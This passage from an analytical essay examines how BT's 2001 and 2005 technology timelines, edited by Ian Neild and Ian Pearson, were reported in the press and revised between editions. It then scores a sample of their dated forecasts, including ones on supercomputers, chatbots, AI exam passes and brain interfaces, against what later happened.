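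Technology sites kept the parts of the interview that suited their readers. Engadget's *Pearson sees downloaded brains in our future* included a joke about uploaded people riding light cycles and left out the PlayStation. BetaNews' *Excuse Me, I Have To Download* (2005) included the console and the global debate, but no longer described the conscious computer as superhuman. VideoGamer's *Playstation 5 to be as powerful as the human brain* put the future console in the headline, but also gave the dates for uploading and the conscious computer. Its wording also implies that Pearson was at Sony's launch, when he had only mentioned the launch to the Observer as a sign of things to come.

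As others repeated it, Pearson's claim that engineers could make a conscious computer became a forecast that conscious robots would exist. He had told the Observer that it was "possible to make" such a computer before 2020. Elon University, on a web page that collects predictions, reports him as projecting that robots "will be fully conscious" by then, with superhuman intelligence. Years later, the magazine Salvo was still quoting his 2050 forecast in the present tense, as something he "predicts".

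### The edition of August 2005

BT published its next timeline three months after the interview, with Neild and Pearson as editors. They sorted several hundred entries under 18 subjects, from artificial intelligence to wearable technology, and gave ranges of years instead of the single years used in the 2001 timeline. The ranges up to 2020 span five years and overlap, as in 2006–2010, 2008–2012 and 2011–2015. Later entries are dated only by decade.

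Ranges are a fairer way to present guesses than single years, but these are less informative than they seem because their width depends only on how far away the date is. The timeline gives the same range, 2008–2012, for the first bacterium assembled from scratch, an AI entity passing a GCSE and online voting in the UK, though the editors can hardly have been equally sure of three such different events. As in earlier editions, they gave no probabilities.

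In a disclaimer in the preface, Neild wrote that the authors and BT did not necessarily approve of "what we are predicting will happen", then added in the next sentence, "We are just saying they are possible". If the entries are predictions, most of them should come true in their ranges, but if they are only possibilities, none of them has to. BT's publicity treated them as predictions. Its announcement, which a blog reproduced in part as *BT's Technology Timeline predicts what the next 50 years hold*, cited an accuracy rate of 80 to 90 per cent for the first timeline, a figure that makes sense only for predictions.

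Neild's suggestion for using the list makes more sense, because an entry with a bad date can still start a useful argument in a workshop, though it would be a poor basis for buying equipment. Companies had often started workshops with the list. Neild advised readers to ask of each entry whether it was likely, whether the date was too soon or too late, and whether the idea was ludicrous or frightening. He also advised them to imagine going back several decades and explaining present-day life to people then. In the announcement, he added that thinking about the future of education or lifestyles would affect how BT developed its broadband network.

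BT also put a graphical version online, with entries scattered along scrolling sine waves that kept disappearing. Green Motor's *What wheels may come* (2005) suggested that the two men might have invented the worst graphical user interface in the world, and listed the motoring predictions for readers who didn't want to use it. Most of the dates in that list are the first year of the range given in the text edition. But it dates fully auto-piloted cars to 2021, while the text edition gives 2016–2020, so the online version may have differed from the text.

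### Which dates moved

The 2005 timeline kept roughly the same dates as the 2001 edition for the AI entity's school exams, its first degree, and a desktop computer as fast as a brain. Other entries moved by several years.

| Entry | November 2001 | August 2005 | Change in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers write most of their own software | 2005 | 2013–2017 | 8 to 12 later |
| AI entity passes a GCSE | 2010 | 2008–2012 | old date within range |
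| Supercomputer exceeds 1 exaFLOPS | 2010 | 2011–2015 | 1 to 5 later |
| AI entity gains a degree | 2013 | 2013–2017 | old date within range |
| Desktop computer as fast as the brain | 2015 | 2013–2017 | old date within range |
| AI entity gains a PhD | 2016 | 2020s | 4 to 13 later |
| AI entity wins a Nobel Prize | 2018 | 2020s | 2 to 11 later |
| Thought recognition as everyday input | 2025 | 2016–2020 | 5 to 9 earlier |
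| Full direct brain link | 2030 | 2020s | 1 to 10 earlier |
| Artificial brain | 2035 | 2040s | 5 to 14 later |

The editors had to change the first entry because it was already 2005 and computers were not writing most of their own software. The exaFLOPS machine was also unlikely to arrive by 2010, since engineers would have had to make supercomputers about 14,000 times faster than the BlueGene speed in the CNN report. Even reaching exaFLOPS speed by 2015, the last year of the new range, required doubling supercomputer speed about every nine months.

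The remaining changes suggest that Neild and Pearson had become less confident about machines doing original work and more confident about reading signals from the brain. The PhD and the Nobel Prize, which both slipped, require original work, whereas an exam tests existing knowledge. They may have been encouraged by brain research such as a 2004 operation in which surgeons implanted electrodes in the brain of a paralysed man, who could then move a cursor by thinking about it. That was still far from a full link, and the entry for one may have moved by as little as a year. All of this is guesswork, because the editors gave no reasons for any of the changes.

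The 2005 timeline delays the AI entity's PhD and fills the gap with a master's degree in 2016–2020. It also adds a prediction that the entity, having won a Nobel Prize, will set up a higher prize of its own in the 2030s.

### AI at work, at war and in parliament

Several AI entries that were not on the 2001 list concern politics and employment. In 2013–2017, people would start to notice AI as a source of redundancy (layoffs), and "scalable AI" would become a major military threat. An AI would be a member of parliament in 2016–2020, and AI entities would get the vote in the 2020s.

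The redundancy entry is the most useful of these. Pearson had been forecasting for years that machines would take over office work, but this entry gives a date for when people would notice, so a later reader can check it against surveys and newspapers. It does not specify how many jobs would be lost. The military entry is much vaguer because the editors did not define "scalable" or say whom the AI would threaten. "Scalable" might describe a system that becomes more capable when its owner adds computers, or a weapon that is cheap to copy.

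The two political entries are in an odd order, with an AI sitting in parliament before AI entities can vote. The law could work that way, but more likely the editors still dated each entry separately. The same thing seems to have happened with jobs. The timeline puts an anti-technology subculture, caused by the replacement of people, in 2011–2015, slightly earlier than the range in which people start to notice that AI is taking their jobs.

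### 2050 or 2075

The main list has no entry for mind uploading, even though Pearson had told the Observer in May, "We are very serious about it". The closest item is a wild card, "Immortality chip - people move into cyberspace", whose earliest possible date is 2075. That is 25 years later than when Pearson thought a rich person could be uploaded.

The two would be consistent if "People move into cyberspace" refers to a mass migration once uploading is routine, which Pearson expected by 2075 or 2080. But then an event he expected to become routine appears in an appendix of improbable ones, alongside time travel, which has the same earliest date. Neild may also have been more sceptical than Pearson, or perhaps nobody compared the appendix with the interview.

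The forecast of a conscious computer has the opposite problem. In the interview, Pearson thought a superhuman one was possible before 2020. This agrees with the wild cards, which say self-aware machine intelligence could arrive as early as 2015. It fits less well with the main list, which has an AI entity earning a PhD in the 2020s and robots surpassing people mentally and physically in the 2030s. The interview date makes most sense as the earliest that engineers might succeed, which is how the appendix defines its dates, though readers of the news reports had no way of knowing that.

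Some readers of the timeline missed the distinction too. Elon University's page lists developments from the 2005 edition for 2016 to 2025, and two of them, life expectancy approaching 100 and fuel cells replacing internal combustion engines, are wild cards. In 2002, Derbyshire made the same mistake about life expectancy.

Later that year, Martínez (2005) reported a third date for uploading. *In the Next 50 Years, Technology Will Change Our Lives* credited BT's forecasters with predicting that people would transfer the information in a human brain to a machine by 2051. The text edition contains no such prediction. Martínez also sorted the developments after 2020 into five-year periods, while the text edition sorts them only by decade, so he probably took his dates from the online version with the sine waves. If he copied them correctly, BT was publishing two dates, 24 years apart, for much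 the same event.

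## How the dates turned out

Finney judged in 2002 that about a third of the entries for that year and the next were coming true. Pearson and BT quoted a much higher figure, usually 85 per cent, which still appeared in Pearson's profiles long after he left the company.

### The 85 per cent claim

In a January 2002 Telegraph story, Derbyshire wrote that about 85 per cent of the short-range predictions from a 1993 exercise had been "accurate to the year". He named three that Pearson said had come true: number-plate recognition systems in use in 1996, a wristwatch television in 1997, and flat, high-resolution television screens a metre across in the shops in 1998.

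Later claims about accuracy were broader. In an August 2005 announcement, reproduced in *BT's Technology Timeline predicts what the next 50 years hold*, BT claimed 80 to 90 per cent accuracy for the first timeline as a whole, without limiting the figure to short-range predictions or to the exact year. BT cited text messages, email spam and web search engines as successes. In April 2010, three years after he left BT, Pearson (2010) wrote in *The Future is 30 Years Away* that with experience a forecaster could get "85-90% of it about right at the ten year horizon". Profiles from his later career as a consultant give his accuracy as 85 per cent for forecasts either 10 or 10 to 15 years ahead.

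These claims differ in how far ahead the forecasts looked and how strictly they were judged. The three predictions in the Telegraph were due three to five years after 1993. Engineers in 1993 could already see prototypes of much that shops would sell by 1998. Forecasting ten years ahead is much harder, though "about right" is a looser standard than the exact year. The 1993 exercise could not have supported a claim made in 2002 about 15-year forecasts, because its 15-year forecasts were not due until 2008.

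The 85 per cent figure is the forecasters' own estimate, and neither BT nor Pearson appears to have published the scoring behind any version of it. To check it, a reader would need the predictions, the outcome of each, the rule for close calls and the name of the judge.

Pearson's three examples are also mixed. British police had been trying out number-plate readers since about 1980, so forecasting that they would be "in use" in 1996 was close to describing the present. Seiko had sold a television watch in 1982, although the wearer had to carry the tuner in a pocket. The flat-screen forecast was a success. Plasma sets measuring 42 inches, a little over a metre from corner to corner, went on sale in 1997 for about $15,000.

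Pearson had already admitted to the Telegraph that he had made errors with virtual reality, and by 2010 he had conceded others. He wrote that bandwidth and AI were falling behind and that virtual reality was "still only embryonic". Memory, processing speed and storage were about where he had expected, while mobile phones had advanced much further than he expected. He also conceded that before the mid-1990s very few people had expected satellite navigation to have the impact it did. An accuracy rate leaves out omissions of this kind because it covers only the predictions that somebody made.

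### Twelve entries from 2001

The November 2001 edition is old enough to check. In the table below, an entry passes on its stated year if the development arrived by the end of that year, and passes the looser test if it arrived no more than five years late. Computer speeds are peak speeds, meaning what the processors could do if none of them ever had to wait. An entry is "too vague" if it passes on one sensible reading and fails on another. A vaguely worded entry that fails on every sensible reading counts as a failure.

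| Entry | Date given | What happened | By the stated year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip with 1 billion transistors | 2009 | Intel processor, 2006 | yes | yes |
| Petaflops Blue Gene computer | 2005 | 2009, on peak speed | no | yes |
| ExaFLOPS supercomputer | 2010 | Frontier, 2022 | no | no |
| Real-time translation | 2004 | web text, 1997; video calls, 2014 | too vague | too vague |
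| Chatbots that 95% of people cannot tell from a person | 2005 | roughly 2025, in short conversations | no | no |
| Machines write most software | 2011 | at leading AI companies, mid-2020s | no | no |
| AI entity passes an A level | 2011 | comparable exams, 2023 | no | no |
| AI entity gains a PhD | 2016 | no degree awarded; research of that standard, mid-2020s | no | no |
| AI entity wins a Nobel Prize | 2018 | has not happened | no | no |
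| Electronic life form has basic rights | 2020 | has not happened | no | no |
| Electronic memory enhancement | 2020 | experiment on patients, 2018; no product | too vague | too vague |
| Thought recognition as everyday input | 2025 | a few dozen trial patients | no | open until 2030 |

The hardware entries are the easiest to judge. Intel's dual-core Itanium 2 of July 2006 had 1.72 billion transistors, so the predicted chip arrived three years early. The Blue Gene entry was hardly a forecast, since IBM had already announced the project in December 1999. It planned to spend $100 million and about five years building a petaflops machine to study how proteins fold. By late 2005 the largest Blue Gene had reached 281 teraflops on the standard benchmark, a little over a quarter of the target.

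The Blue Gene entry passes the looser test only because the table uses peak speed. A Blue Gene at Jülich in Germany reached a peak of one petaflops in 2009. No Blue Gene reached that speed on the benchmark, which times a real calculation, until 2012, so the entry would fail by that measure. The exaFLOPS entry fails by either measure. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first machine to pass one exaFLOPS on the benchmark, in May 2022.

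"Real-time translation" is ambiguous. The Babel Fish website translated typed text within seconds in 1997, four years before Pearson and Neild published the entry. If they meant translating a call between two people speaking different languages, it arrived ten years late, with Microsoft's first public trial of Skype Translator in December 2014.

### Exams and conversation

In *Peering into the future* (Wakefield, 2002), Pearson told the BBC that he expected robots to be able to answer general questions by 2006 without being prepared for them, sit GCSEs by 2010 and take A levels a few years later. IBM's Watson answered unseen general knowledge questions well enough to beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, five years after Pearson's date for general questions and the year the timeline had given for the A level.

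The closest result to a pass within the five-year margin came from Japan in 2015, when the Todai Robot, a set of programs from the National Institute of Informatics, scored 511 out of 950 on a mock university entrance exam. The average candidate scored 416. This was a different exam, much of it multiple choice, and the researchers had built separate programs for separate subjects, so counting them as an "AI entity" is generous. OpenAI's GPT-4 is a better match. In March 2023 the company reported that this single model had earned the top grade in several Advanced Placement exams, including biology, but only two out of five in English literature. American pupils take these exams at about the same age as British pupils take A levels.

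Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported the closest test of the chatbot prediction in 2025. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. This differs from 95 per cent of people being unable to tell, because judges who cannot tell will still guess right half the time. No chatbot of 2005 or 2010 came near that standard, however it is interpreted.

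Even on the most favourable view, the forecast about software was more than ten years out. Google said in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of its new code, with engineers reviewing it, and by 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. Nobody has a count for all the software in the world.

### Degrees, prizes and rights

The PhD, the Nobel Prize and the basic rights all need an institution to grant them, and AI systems have gained the abilities without receiving the honours. By 2026 they had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, which is well beyond what a doctorate requires, but no university appears to have awarded an AI system a degree. The PhD entry came true about ten years late if judged only on ability, but it has not come true if taken literally.

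No machine has won a Nobel Prize. The closest case is the 2024 chemistry prize, half of which went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in October 2017 that it had made a talking robot called Sophia a citizen. The government never explained what rights the robot had acquired, so the announcement is better treated as publicity than as fulfilment of the entry on rights. Courts and legislatures elsewhere have limited AI's legal status. Utah passed a law in 2024 against recognising AI as a legal person, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright.

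### Memory and thought

In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues in the United States reported that they had improved memory-test performance by about a third in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in place for medical reasons. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories, and stimulated it with patterns based on each patient's successful recall. The timeline's date for "electronic memory enhancement" was two years too late if the entry meant a demonstration that it can work, but the prediction failed if it meant something a healthy person can buy.

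The thought recognition forecast is easier to judge because it includes the word "everyday". Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, put its first device in a patient in January 2024 and had reported twelve users by September 2025. Some of them control a computer for hours a day by imagining movements, so it is an everyday input for them, but not for everyone else. Pearson and Neild's forecast could still pass the looser test, which runs to 2030, but the number of users would have to grow enormously.

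The 2005 edition, which brought this entry forward to 2016–2020, made the forecast worse.

### How the rule changes the score

Excluding the two vague entries, one of ten predictions came true by its stated year. Allowing five more years raises this to two of nine, with thought recognition left out because its five-year window is still open. Measuring Blue Gene by its benchmark speed instead of its peak speed would cut that to one of nine. Using peak speed and counting both vague entries as successes gives three of twelve by the stated year and four of eleven within five years. None meets the standard the Telegraph reported, accuracy to the year, because even the billion-transistor chip came in the wrong year. Regardless of date, about half the predictions had come true by 2026.

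These figures cover only a sample of the roughly 500 entries in the 2001 timeline, so they can't be used as an accuracy rate for the whole. The sample leans heavily towards AI, and most of its failures share a cause. Pearson and Neild expected machines to handle language and general reasoning much sooner than they did, so the dates for the chatbot, the A level, the PhD and the Nobel Prize were all too early. Counting these as four separate errors exaggerates how much we can learn about the forecasters from the sample.

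A different dozen forecasts could have a better record. Wakefield's article mentions a forecast that scientists would bring the first organism back to life by 2006. In 2003 a team in Spain cloned a bucardo, a wild goat that had died out three years earlier, and the kid lived for several minutes. The forecast might count as correct, depending on how long the animal had to survive.

Other scorers have met the same difficulties. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the American grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, discusses whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would fulfil a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. The term "AI entity" in the BT lists raises much the same problem.

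One remedy is to use several judges. Open Philanthropy reports that a researcher named Albright had eight experts independently grade 100 technology forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". Albright counted a forecast as accurate only if its average grade was "Okay" or better. The middle grade, "Not Yet", was for things that might still happen. A panel could grade the BT timelines this way, but it would still have to decide how late a development could arrive and still count as correctly forecast.

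A forecaster's score can depend heavily on who grades the forecasts. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, reviewed his own forecasts for 2009 and found 86 per cent of them correct or essentially correct. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, graded Kurzweil independently and gave him 7 per cent. The two figures may cover different forecasts, so the grading may explain only part of the gap, but the gap is still a good reason not to rely on Pearson's 85 per cent.

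### Cerillion's review of the 1995 list

In 2025 the software vendor Cerillion compared nine dated telecoms and computing forecasts from "200 futures for 2020" with what had happened. It gave no scoring rule and did not explain how it chose the nine. It picked entries that would interest its customers, though it has no obvious reason to flatter or embarrass BT.

The most successful forecast was for a computer faster than 10 teraflops, which Pearson and Cochrane had expected in 2004. Cerillion credits IBM's ASCI White, unveiled in 2001 with a theoretical speed of 12.3 teraflops, which makes the forecast three years too late. That figure is again a peak speed, but Japan's Earth Simulator reached a measured 35.9 teraflops in 2002, still two years earlier than forecast.

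The virtual reality entries did badly, as Pearson had admitted. Cerillion found that home virtual reality was essentially non-existent in 1999, the year the timeline gave for its use in the living area, and that the first home headset with any commercial success was the Oculus Rift development kit of 2013. Another entry predicted that many people in different places would be sharing a virtual space in 2005. This did not happen with headsets until VRChat in 2017. But Second Life, an online world viewed on an ordinary screen, had opened in 2003, and the forecast was right if that counts as a virtual space.

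Several of the other predictions failed because the industry solved the problem in a different way. Broadband ISDN was forecast to be in widespread use by 1998, but internet technology overtook it. Speech dialling is now common, but the phone or a data centre recognises the words rather than the telephone exchange. A single personal number for all of someone's phones and accounts, due in 2009, still hasn't arrived, and Britain's version became known for fraud and high charges. Such errors could be costly for a telephone company, since it would have been buying broadband ISDN and advanced exchanges.

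Early results may also have misled the forecasters. In about 2000, Cochrane told AFCEA's magazine that forecasts were coming true ahead of schedule, which he said showed that technology was speeding up. BT's lists from that period moved the supercomputer dates much earlier. Peak speeds rose about a hundredfold between ASCI White and the first petaflops machine in 2008, doubling roughly every 13 months, but the next thousandfold increase took until 2022, with speeds doubling about every 17 months. Neither rate was nearly fast enough to produce an exaFLOPS machine by 2010.

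### What happens to fulfilled entries

Scoring a single edition can also understate the timelines' accuracy, because the editors deleted predictions that had come true and carried the rest forward. The 2001 edition therefore left out the successes of the 1990s, such as the flat television screen, but predictions that kept failing could appear in every edition.

Suppose a list has 100 entries and 60 come true on time. The editors delete those, give the other 40 new dates, and add 60 new entries that are, on average, as easy as those on the old list. If the new entries again have a 60 per cent chance of success but the leftovers, being harder, have only a 20 per cent chance, the second list will score 44 per cent. The score falls because the list now has more difficult entries, even though the forecasters are no worse than before.

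Redating entries also makes the timelines look more accurate, because anyone who scores only the later edition won't see the earlier miss. The 2001 edition gave 2005 as the date when computers would write most of their own software, and the 2005 edition moved this to 2013–2017. A fair test would follow each entry from its first appearance through every later edition and count the original date as well as the revisions. This would require the complete lists from 1991 onwards, but much of what survives from the 1990s is in newspaper selections and reprints.

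### Planning aids

BT's answer was that the lists were for planning. In the 2005 announcement, Neild said they let organisations design products "with future customers in mind", and he had suggested using them to start arguments. On this view, a missed date matters little if the prediction made somebody think about the right subject. According to the announcement, the first timeline pointed to online retail and travel businesses years before most people used the internet. A planner who took that seriously in the early 1990s would have done well without knowing the year.

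The defence that the timelines were meant to provoke discussion is reasonable for the general subjects on the list but weaker for the dates. BT advertised an accuracy rate, which it had no need to do if the dates were only there for discussion. Planners also have to decide when to spend money, and a forecast that is wrong by twelve years, like the one for the exaFLOPS machine, doesn't help them do that.

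Forecasts can also do damage when people act on them. *What we got wrong*, published by the European Union Institute for Security Studies, links Paul Ehrlich's prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve to World Bank chief Robert McNamara's declaration that overpopulation was a graver threat than nuclear war.

Other futurists, like BT's, avoided the question of how accurate their forecasts were. Hines (2009), in *How accurate are your forecasts*, admitted that futurists "often lack credible responses" when asked about it. Hines, who taught futures studies at the University of Houston, thought the best way to answer was to revisit forecasts that clients had specifically requested as a best guess. He used a 1997 book about 2025 that he had helped write for 18 large organisations. Apart from the wild cards, the BT lists never separated best guesses from prompts for discussion,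 so nobody can apply his method to them.

### Pearson in 2016

Pearson kept revising some of his dates. The 2005 timeline had put a full link between brain and computer in the 2020s. In his 2010 post, he thought it would not happen before 2040 and would not become common until the 2050s or 2060s. In 2016 he told Business Insider that around 2045 or 2050 engineers could connect brains to computers closely enough that people would believe they were living in a virtual world.

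Pearson did not change his 2020 date for a conscious computer. In 2016, eleven years after the Observer interview, he still thought it possible that Google DeepMind would have a computer by 2020 that was both superhuman and conscious, and added, "That could be the beginning of the end, really." He thought it very feasible that computers would gain consciousness by 2025 if they had not done so already.

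This is hard to reconcile with the 2010 post, where he wrote that AI was falling behind and that some of the machines people had imagined in the 1960s were still at least 20 years away. He may have changed his mind because of progress at DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in March 2016. By the end of 2020 DeepMind had superhuman programs for several games and a very good one for predicting protein structures, but nothing that could outdo people at everything. Researchers had no agreed test for consciousness in 2020 and still have none, so neither Pearson nor his critics could settle that half of the forecast.
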